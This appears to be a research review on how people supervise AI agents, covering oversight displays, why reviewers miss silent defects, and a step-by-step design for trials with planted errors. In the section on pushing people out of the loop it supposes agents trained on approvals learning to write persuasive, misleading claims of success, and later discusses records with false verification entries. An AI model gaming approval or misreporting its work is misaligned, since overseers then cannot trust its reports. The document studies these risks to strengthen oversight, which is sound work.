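| Intervention correct when the person stepped in | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Intervention correct by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

People trusted the system more, felt more in control, and used its rollback function more, but they were no more successful at stepping in. The higher score on the questions isn't strong evidence of better understanding, because only eight people answered them in both conditions.

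Yang, Pu and colleagues treat the equal success rates as a check that neither condition offered easier opportunities to intervene, not as a test of the display. The replay fixed the agent's actions but not the participants', so the equal rates also provide no evidence that TaskVM helped.

However, the individual results suggest that the comparison was a poor test. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, and nobody with both. If success in one condition were independent of success in the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Something else in the set-up, perhaps which tasks each person received, probably determined many of the outcomes.

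*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of why programmers miss defects in an agent's work, distinguishes "perceived oversight" (how carefully and successfully people think they have checked) from "effective oversight" (whether they found and dealt with the defect). TaskVM clearly improved perceived oversight, but there is no evidence yet that it improved effective oversight.

### Warnings that people leave unresolved

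A display can also point out doubtful assumptions so that the supervisor doesn't have to find them. *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that analyse data. Of the mistakes it detected, 56% were unverified assumptions about how the data were organised. Users were more likely to act on a warning that came with a clear fix. They seldom acted on warnings about what the data meant. They revised the work after two of these warnings and asked a question about one.

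This is a problem for a list of assumptions, because many of the most important entries require the same kind of judgement. An entry is probably more useful if the supervisor can see from it what to do next. For example, the family can answer "Washington residents pay less. Do you live there?" with a yes or no, but if the entry is "Residency assumed", they have to work out why residency matters.

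Research on agents that operate a computer has found a similar gap between seeing a problem and fixing it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of several ways to oversee such agents, in which the choice of method had more effect on how often users were exposed to problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

### Trials of displayed reasoning

Other researchers have tested displays of the reasoning behind a single answer. These trials are less direct evidence about supervising agents, because the reader can usually check the answer without leaving the page, but some are much larger.

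*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The other groups saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, as lines of simple code, or as a graph that linked each number to the calculation that produced it. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with the text and 85.6% with the graph, and the other two formats fell in between.

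Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, however, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Students who used the graph identified the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read the text. This result is stronger, because suspicion alone wouldn't tell them which step was wrong. It is good evidence that a clearer layout can help people find an error when they have all the information they need. The aquarium family lacks some of that information, because no arrangement of the agent's sum shows what a child's ticket really costs.

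More structure doesn't always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors in reasoning that the language model GPT-5 had written in six formats.

| Format | Faulty step identified | Error reported in correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
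| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people were much worse at finding the faulty step when they used it. They also reported more errors that weren't there. Each person judged only one example in each format, so the difference in false reports could come from as few as three or four answers, but the gap in finding the faulty step is harder to dismiss.

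The two trials may disagree because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked. Lim, Shin and Hong had the model write new reasoning for each format, so their versions could differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure. A heading such as "Plan" may not help if the text beneath it is harder to check.

In a smaller trial, *ReTrace* (2025), two organised views of a model's reasoning did not improve accuracy. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw reasoning, and 16 and 17 with the organised views. The questions were easy, which left almost no room for improvement, so the trial was a poor test of whether the views help.

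The kind of task can even reverse the effect. *Graphionale* (2026) reports a trial in which 204 people saw a model's reasoning either as text or as a graph. On verbal puzzles, people who saw the graph were less likely to trust wrong answers and corrected more errors, mainly on the harder questions. On puzzles about visual patterns, they corrected fewer errors than people who read the text. The graph described the patterns in words, so people had to match those words to the pictures before they could check the reasoning. A written list of requirements might have the same weakness when an agent designs a web page, because the supervisor needs to see the page itself.

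People found the graph less satisfying on verbal puzzles, where it improved their results, and more satisfying on visual ones, where it made their results worse. Trust was also a poor guide to performance in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where higher trust in a model and more agreement with its answers were associated with worse detection of flaws in its reasoning.

### Explanations and sources

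A record can support a result by explaining it or by linking to evidence, and these have different effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested them separately in an experiment where 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Some of the model's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

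Explanations were better than sources at getting people to rely on correct answers. But sources also reduced overreliance on wrong answers, while explanations can increase it, as Lim, Shin and Hong note in their account of the same study. A source gives the reader something to check the answer against, whereas an explanation usually comes from the model that made the mistake and can make a wrong answer sound more reasonable.

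This suggests that the link to the aquarium's price page may be more valuable than the sentence explaining the agent's calculation. Participants in the third Grunde-McLaughlin study had both, so their results can't show whether one helped them catch errors while the other persuaded them to accept some. A trial that varied the two separately on long agent runs could test this.

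## Why supervisors still miss errors, and what helps

A link to a source helps a supervisor catch a wrong price only if they open it, and supervisors often check something else. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake and colleagues, October 2026) recorded how 36 people checked a coding agent's work, and the records are detailed enough to show where the checking failed.

### Confident and wrong

Each participant worked through six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code passed the automatic tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. In the remaining two, the code visibly failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen a brief that listed every requirement.

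They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for problems.

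Dissanayake and colleagues looked at three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is the feeling of having checked well, which they measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is the visible work of checking, such as reading code, running examples or going back to the requirements. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. People could feel careful and do a lot of checking but still miss the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests.

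| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In about four-fifths of the misses, the person never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

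Thoroughness ratings were more informative than confidence ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher for the defect they resolved. "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" may therefore be a better question for a supervisor than "Are you confident?"

The study did not test a shared task representation. Everyone had the same brief, which didn't list assumptions or mark which requirements the tests had covered, so the results can't show whether a fuller record would have helped. They do show that people miss errors even when they can look up every requirement. The 39% figure also depends on which defects were used, since participants resolved one of them in 9 of 12 attempts and another in only 1 of 12.

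### How a clear record can mislead

Supervisors may accept a wrong result because the process behind it seems reasonable. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to explain their verdicts on the flowchart, the cited summary and the specification, those who had accepted a wrong result most often gave this reason. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found the same habit in interviews with 17 developers. Several judged the agent's work by its plan, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Agents often depart from their plans, and an agent that follows a good plan can still get a detail wrong, such as a price.

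A record can also influence what people think to check. Another participant accepted a wrong result because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The display may well have suggested those criteria. A family that sees a source beside each of five requirements has little reason to check whether the aquarium sells a cheaper family ticket.

A finished answer may also make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people answered six hard questions about films. Some gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and could decline to answer without losing money. People were less willing to decline when AI advice was available, even if the advice was wrong. A supervisor who has to accept or reject a record should therefore have a third option,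 "I can't tell".

Easy checks can lead supervisors to skip decisive ones. In the sample aquarium record, the family can confirm in seconds that the agent counted four people and multiplied $90 by four, but to check the child's price, they have to pick a date on the ticket page. After two or three quick confirmations, they may feel they have checked the record. This may be one reason the list of requirements in the earlier trial made people more confident in the errors they accepted. Several of the developers likewise treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, because test results are much quicker to read than code.

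Finally, people put in less effort after repeated success. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. *Looks Fine to Me* has some evidence that this can happen quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

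Supervisors are partly right to check a reliable agent less. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and always catches any error. If one run in five is wrong, the supervisor spends an average of 50 minutes for each error found. If one run in fifty is wrong, it takes more than eight hours. A record can shorten each review, but when errors are rare, supervisors will still feel that finding one is unlikely.

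### Stating expectations before seeing the record

A supervisor who knows what a correct result should look like can sometimes spot a wrong one quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biologist whose agent had to work out when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. Before relying on the agent's labels, he looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so the two lines should move in opposite directions, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check misses some errors. For example, a common programming mistake shifts every label by one video frame, and the plot still looks fine.

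Writing the expectation down first should also reduce anchoring, the pull of a figure one has already seen, but it doesn't eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates, and time pressure strengthened the pull. If the aquarium family expected a child's ticket to cost $25 and the record listed $20, a similar shift would move their estimate to about $22.50.

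Splitting the difference is reasonable if both estimates are equally good and nobody can look up the answer. The aquarium's price is on its website, so the family should treat the disagreement as a reason to check it. The record can help by keeping the family's figure next to the agent's and flagging the difference.

This takes the supervisor a minute or two per job and requires some knowledge of the subject. A family that has never heard of resident prices won't expect any, but it can still list what ought to affect the price, such as the children's ages and the days of the visits, and check whether the record covers them.

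### Putting unresolved items first

One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted the display to highlight unverified requirements. Another preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other designs conveyed unjustified confidence. Moving such items to the top takes almost no effort, but someone or something has to identify them first.

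Language models are not yet good at identifying which of an agent's decisions needs the user's attention. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on this task, using the logs of about 100 real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. The models' scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. When a program first organised the log into a graph of linked evidence, the best score was 0.52.

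Putting an incomplete list of unresolved items first can lead supervisors to miss more errors if they stop reading below it. Suppose they catch 40% of errors when the entries are in no particular order, but with unresolved items first, they catch 90% of the errors at the top and only 10% of those further down.

| Share of errors that reach the top | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 25% | 30% |
| 37.5% | 40% |
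| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% |

In this example, the new order helps only if more than 37.5% of the errors reach the top. Supervisors can limit the harm by also checking one or two randomly chosen entries marked "Met". No trial covered here has isolated the effect of the order.

### Naming the test that would expose an error

For each important requirement, the record could name a test that would fail if the agent had got it wrong. For the billing task, the test would be "Enter a charge and an equal refund; the total should be zero." For the aquarium, it could be "Choose a Saturday on the ticket page and compare the price for a five-year-old to $20."

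*Looks Fine to Me* gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Participants ran checks that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and they resolved 26 of these (74%). If a record had led everyone to such a check, and they had resolved defects at the same rate, they would have resolved about 53 of the 71 defects instead of 28. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who devised a good test themselves were probably better at interpreting the result.

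The main difficulty is deciding who writes the test. If an agent misreads a requirement, it may write a test that its incorrect code passes. It is safer to have someone else, or a separate model that hasn't seen the agent's work, write the test from the requirement. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted people to review every test case and take full responsibility for it. Supervisors would then read tests instead of code, which is less work only if the tests are short.

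### Forcing a judgement before acceptance

Some interfaces make people answer a question before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. The idea began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists are one example. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. People often found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

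Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI-written plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In their study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained an error. One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth received no prompt.

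The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and the what-if group accepted the most. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither did from the group without a prompt. So the trial doesn't establish that prompting people to look for assumptions is better than giving them no prompt.

In a further analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were less than half those in the group without a prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). But this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results. It also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, again the opposite of the raw results. Both reversals would occur if the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback had been accidentally swapped. If so, the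 adjusted result would favour the prompt, but only Ghosh and colleagues can confirm whether this happened.

The prompts made no significant difference to how demanding participants found the work. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, even though the group that received it accepted more flawed plans than any other group.

In a shared record, the prompt should probably be a question about a particular entry, like the ones suggested earlier for reconfirming a record, and appear only when the answer matters.

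### Time, expertise and authority

All of these measures assume that the supervisor can act on what they find. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology lab that tests agents, argue that this is often untrue. In their account, builders and policymakers rely on the user to keep the system safe without giving them what they need to do it. The user needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it and step in while there is still time. A good record mainly helps the user see what the system is doing, and an editable one also gives them some control.

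A record can help supervisors most with their lack of time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour. A one-page record could cut this to a few minutes, but an employer could still give the supervisor ten times as many runs to review. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

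Expertise is harder to supply. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even seasoned developers trusted the agent more readily on work they knew less well. One had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

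A record can supply a missing fact, such as the existence of resident prices, but it is less able to replace knowledge of how the work should be done. In the biology lab, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and its figures passed because they happened to be close to the true averages. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work. The requirement "average each fly first, then the group" would have made the shortcut easy to see, but only someone who knew the lab's methods could have written it.

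Supervisors get their authority from the organisation. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar whose participants named causal power, the ability to change what the system does, as one condition of effective oversight. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require private users, such as the aquarium family, to oversee anything.

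A record can list who may stop a run or make the agent repeat it, but the organisation has to grant that power and back the person who uses it. Without that power and backing, a record could even make the supervisor's position worse. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others shaped. If the log shows that a supervisor opened the list of assumptions at 10:40, the entry is convenient evidence against them, even if they had only two minutes to read the list and no right to delay the work.

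### Does agent design push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it depends on. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine takes over, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

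Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern about training. If developers count approvals as a sign of success, a tired supervisor's quick approval rewards whatever made the work easy to approve. Agents could then learn to write confident, skimmable summaries, and people would check even less. This loop is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. Much of their evidence that people lose skills comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots or from users' own reports, so it is unclear how quickly people who supervise agents lose theirs.

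A shared record could reduce approval fatigue by replacing dozens of small requests with a few questions about consequential choices, but it can't keep a supervisor's skills sharp. To maintain those skills, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. These measures take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

One suggestion is to plant known errors and measure what share of them supervisors catch. The feedback might also improve supervisors' checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant. Practice may explain some of the gain, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

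Keeping people alert all the time would take many planted errors. If a failure sharpens attention only for the next task, and the planted errors come at random, half of all reviews would have to contain one for half of the real reviews to benefit. The planted errors must also never reach the real work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff.

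If developers train agents by rewarding records that supervisors accept, the agents may learn to write more persuasive claims that a requirement is met. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding an agent only when an independent check confirms the result, and by giving it credit for reporting a gap that the check also finds.

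## How to run a trial that answers the question

Few of these remedies have been tested individually, and the trials of whole displays differ too much to predict how well a new display will work. A team that wants to know whether its record helps therefore has to test it with its own agent and supervisors. The team should settle all five steps below before the first participant reviews a run.

### Step one: mix known errors with correct results

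The team needs a set of finished runs and must know which ones are wrong. The runs should include several kinds of error, because a record may expose one kind and hide another.

| Kind of error | Aquarium example |
|---|---|
| Misread goal | The agent compares the passes with a multi-attraction ticket instead of day tickets |
| Wrong assumption | It charges a Tacoma family the non-resident price |
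| False state | It records the child's price as found, although the page never loaded |
| Bad execution | It finds the right prices but counts three visits |

Whether an assumption is right can depend on the family, so participants need a short profile with where the family lives and when it plans to visit. Ideally, participants would bring their own tasks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a useful design to follow, with a correct and a wrong version of each of 19 tasks and the same evidence in both. Each participant should see only one version of a task, and the team should rotate every task through all the conditions. Some defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were far harder to find than others, so if tasks are allocated unevenly, a difference in difficulty could easily look like an effect of the display.

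The share of wrong results also matters, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching for a target on a screen missed 7% of targets when half of the screens contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from distractors. Rarity increased this reluctance more when people learned after every screen whether they had been right. Supervisors seldom get such feedback at work, so the team should withhold it until the trial ends.

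These were mostly visual searches, but *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data. So a trial in which half the results are wrong will probably overstate how many errors supervisors catch at work. But if one result in ten is wrong, participants have to review ten runs for every error the team can score. A reasonable compromise is to compare the displays with about a quarter of the results wrong, then run a smaller group at the agent's real error rate.

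Planted errors can also teach people what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added known targets to a search task and found that people then detected more of the real targets, mainly those that resembled the added ones. If most of the planted errors are invented prices, participants may become good only at checking prices.

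Agents fix some of their own errors before anyone needs to act. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors and found that agents repaired 55% of those on desktop tasks and 33% of those on web tasks without help. The typical repair took two or three steps, though the slowest took 78.

If supervisors review finished runs, only the final result should count. A run in which the agent typed the wrong date and then corrected it counts as correct, and the trial should include a few of these to see whether people reject them. The team still has to check each result, because 40% of runs failed even though the agent repaired every recorded error in them.

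Live supervision is harder to score, since stepping in on an error that the agent was about to fix wastes time. The team can copy the run at the moment of the error and let the agent continue several times without help. If it usually recovers, an intervention counts as unnecessary. However, an action that nobody can undo, such as buying the tickets, counts as an error at once. Repair rates on desktop tasks ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team should measure its own agent's rate.

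### Step two: choose conditions that separate the explanations

Every participant should be able to open the trace, as they could at work. The conditions differ in what comes with it.

| Condition | What it adds to the trace | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | Nothing | The starting point |
| Accurate record | A record that correctly describes what the agent did | Against trace only: whether the record helps |
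| False entry | The same record with one false entry | Against the accurate record: whether people check entries or just believe them |
| Expectations first | The accurate record, shown after the supervisor has written down what a correct result should look like | Against the accurate record: whether seeing the agent's version first does harm |

An accurate record can describe a wrong result. If the agent guessed that a child's ticket was $20, an accurate entry lists the price as an estimate, while a false entry gives the aquarium's ticket page as the source. In the condition with false entries, correct results need one too, about something that doesn't change the answer. Otherwise participants could learn that a false entry always means a wrong result.

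The false entry may not have the effect the team expects. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave language models recommendations to review, some of them with a false claim that the assistant had checked the requirement it had broken. The models still caught almost every error. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently, and the models always had the evidence of each error in front of them. The result is still a good reason to measure how often people reject correct work as well as how often they accept errors.

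*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides some support for writing expectations first. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a certain theme. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, although accuracy was similar. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those who worked alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a plain recommendation.

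People who write down their expectations both think harder about the task and see the record later. A fifth group that writes expectations and then sees only the trace would help to separate these two effects.

Giving each participant just one condition is safest, because someone who has written down expectations for four runs may keep forming them mentally in later runs, and someone who has discovered a false entry may distrust every later record.

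### Step three: score each outcome separately

A single accuracy figure can hide the result that matters most, which is whether people do better on the questions the model gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant.

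The team should report at least these five outcomes:

- **Catch rate**, along with the share of catches in which the supervisor named the actual error. Someone who rejects the aquarium result because the layout looks odd hasn't caught the wrong price.
- **False rejections**, including of runs in which the agent repaired its own mistake.
- **Time**, reported separately for correct and wrong results, because a display can save time by encouraging people to skip checks.
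- **Confidence**, again separately. The useful figure is how much more confident people are in the correct results they accept than in the wrong ones.
- **Quality of intervention**. Participants write the correction they would give the agent, the team runs it, and someone checks the new result.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise separates monitoring, which depends on what supervisors can notice, from intervention, which depends on what they can change. The two may not improve together. Suppose a record helps supervisors catch 70 of 100 errors instead of 50, but those who catch the extra errors are less sure how to fix them, so the share of caught errors that get fixed falls from 80% to 60%. The number of errors fixed then rises only from 40 to 42.

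### How signal detection combines catches and false rejections

A supervisor could catch every error by rejecting everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight, which separates a supervisor's tendency to reject work from their ability to tell errors from correct work.

Signal detection theory assumes that every result looks suspicious to the supervisor to some degree, and that the supervisor rejects any result whose suspiciousness passes a threshold. Wrong results look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives an example in which fingerprint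 experts leaned towards calling two prints different, while novices leaned towards calling them the same.

The formulas for d′ and c are those given earlier for automated advice, but H is now the share of wrong results that people reject and F is the share of correct results they reject. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c now means people lean towards accepting results.

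The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why both numbers are useful. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display, but false rejections fell from two to none. A rate of zero would make d′ infinite. For short tests, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
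|---|---|---|
| H, wrong results rejected | 13.5 / 25 = 0.54 | 13.5 / 25 = 0.54 |
| F, correct results rejected | 2.5 / 25 = 0.10 | 0.5 / 25 = 0.02 |
| z(H) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Criterion, c | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, but the catch rate stays at 54% because people in the model became more willing to accept results as they got better at telling right from wrong. If they had kept rejecting 10% of correct results, the higher sensitivity would have let them catch about 81% of the wrong ones. A team that reported only d′ would therefore report a large improvement even though just as many errors got through.

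The improvement may not be real, because it depends on two judgements. One false rejection with the new interface would have reduced its d′ to 1.66. The difference is about as large as its standard error, which is roughly 0.8.

Whether a change in c is good depends on the stakes. The best threshold is

β* = (share correct / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a correct result / cost of accepting a wrong one).

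A supervisor should reject a result when the evidence is more than β* times as likely for a wrong result as for a correct one. If one result in ten is wrong, and accepting a wrong result is as bad as rejecting a correct one, β* is 9, so it makes sense to lean heavily towards accepting. If accepting a wrong result is nine times as bad, β* is 1 and the supervisor should not lean either way.

### Step four: test whether understanding carries the effect

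To find out whether the record works by changing what supervisors understand, the team can use the relatedness ratings described earlier to score convergence and accuracy. Participants give the ratings once after reading the request and again after reviewing the run. Giving the ratings may make people think about residency, so a random half of participants should skip them.

The agent's wrong results are the most informative, because a supervisor who adopts the agent's mistake scores higher on convergence but lower on accuracy. On correct results the two scores tend to rise together, so the team can't tell which one matters.

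The usual next step is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the record changes understanding (a) and how strongly understanding predicts catching errors among people who saw the same display (b). The product ab is supposed to be the part of the record's effect on catching errors that comes from the change in understanding.

The weak point is b, because the team randomly assigned displays but not understanding. *Description, prediction and causation* calls this the "mediation paradox". Suppose 100 people review the same wrong result. Fifty are careful, of whom 80% understand the run well and 80% catch the error. The other fifty are hasty, of whom 20% understand it well and 30% catch the error. Within each group, people who understand the run are no more likely to catch the error. Overall, though, 70% of the people who understand the run catch the error, compared with 40% of the rest,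 because most of the people who understand it are careful.

If a record raised the share of people with good understanding by 20 percentage points, the analysis would attribute about 6 points of extra catches (0.2 × 30) to understanding, even though understanding contributed nothing. Measuring people's care and prior knowledge beforehand reduces the problem but can't remove it. Analysts can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result, as *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* does for two medical trials. Errors in measuring understanding also distort b, and ratings of a handful of concepts are bound to be noisy.

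A better test also randomises understanding, an approach that *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* calls double randomisation. Before the review, randomly chosen people in each condition read a short, true briefing, for example that Washington residents pay less for day tickets. If the briefing raises the catch rate among people who have no record, accurate understanding matters. If the record also adds little for people who have read the briefing, it probably works mainly by supplying such facts.

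Other participants could read a briefing that repeats the agent's mistake as fact, which raises convergence and lowers accuracy. They should catch more errors than people with no briefing if convergence is what helps, and fewer if accuracy is. The team would have to tell them the truth afterwards. Even this test is imperfect, because a briefing about residency also draws participants' attention to it.

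### Step five: set the sample size

The team first decides on the smallest improvement that would justify using the record. If p₁ is the catch rate with the trace only, p₂ is the rate it hopes for and p̄ is their average, the number of wrong results that people must judge in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a rise from 54% to 70%, p̄ is 0.62 and

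n = (1.96 × 0.686 + 0.84 × 0.677)² / 0.16² ≈ 143,

or roughly 145 with a little margin. Smaller improvements need far more.

| Rise in catch rate from 54% to | Judgements of wrong results per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 50 |
| 70% | about 145 |
| 65% | about 310 |
| 60% | about 1,070 |

With 24 wrong results per condition, a trial has only about a one in five chance of detecting a rise to 70%.

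The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges m wrong results and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong results each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the trial needs 232 judgements, or 58 people, in each condition. If a quarter of the results are wrong, each person has to review 16 runs to see four wrong results, which takes 80 minutes at five minutes a run. If a tenth are wrong, each person has to review 40 runs, which takes 200 minutes.

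The analysis also has to account for each person judging several tasks. When *Looks Fine to Me* compared silent defects that came right after a visible failure with those that came later, a test that treated every task as independent gave a p-value of 0.023, while one that grouped tasks by person gave 0.046. The team should also use a few dozen different tasks, because 58 people's judgements of the same four errors reveal little about other errors.

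The team should name one main comparison in advance, normally between the catch rate with the accurate record and the catch rate with the trace only. With four conditions and five outcomes, at least one difference will probably look significant by chance.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More errors caught, no more false rejections | The record improves error detection |
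| More errors caught, more false rejections, same d′ | People became more suspicious, and a plain warning might do as much |
| Same catch rate, fewer false rejections | The record saves needless rework but doesn't stop more errors |
| Fewer errors caught, fewer false rejections, same d′ | The record encourages people to accept whatever they see |
| Same catch rate, less time | Reviews are cheaper, provided people haven't become more confident in the errors they miss |
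| The accurate record helps, but one false entry cancels the gain | People believe the record without checking it, so the team should make its entries more faithful before using it |
| The record helps only when people write expectations first | The agent's version anchors them, or the writing does the work; the fifth group can show which |
| Higher convergence, same accuracy, no more errors caught | People adopted the agent's view of the task |
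| Higher accuracy, no more errors caught | People understand the run better but don't use this in their verdicts |
| More errors caught, no more errors fixed | Supervisors need better ways to correct the agent |
| No clear difference in a small trial | The record may still help or do harm, and the team needs more judgements |
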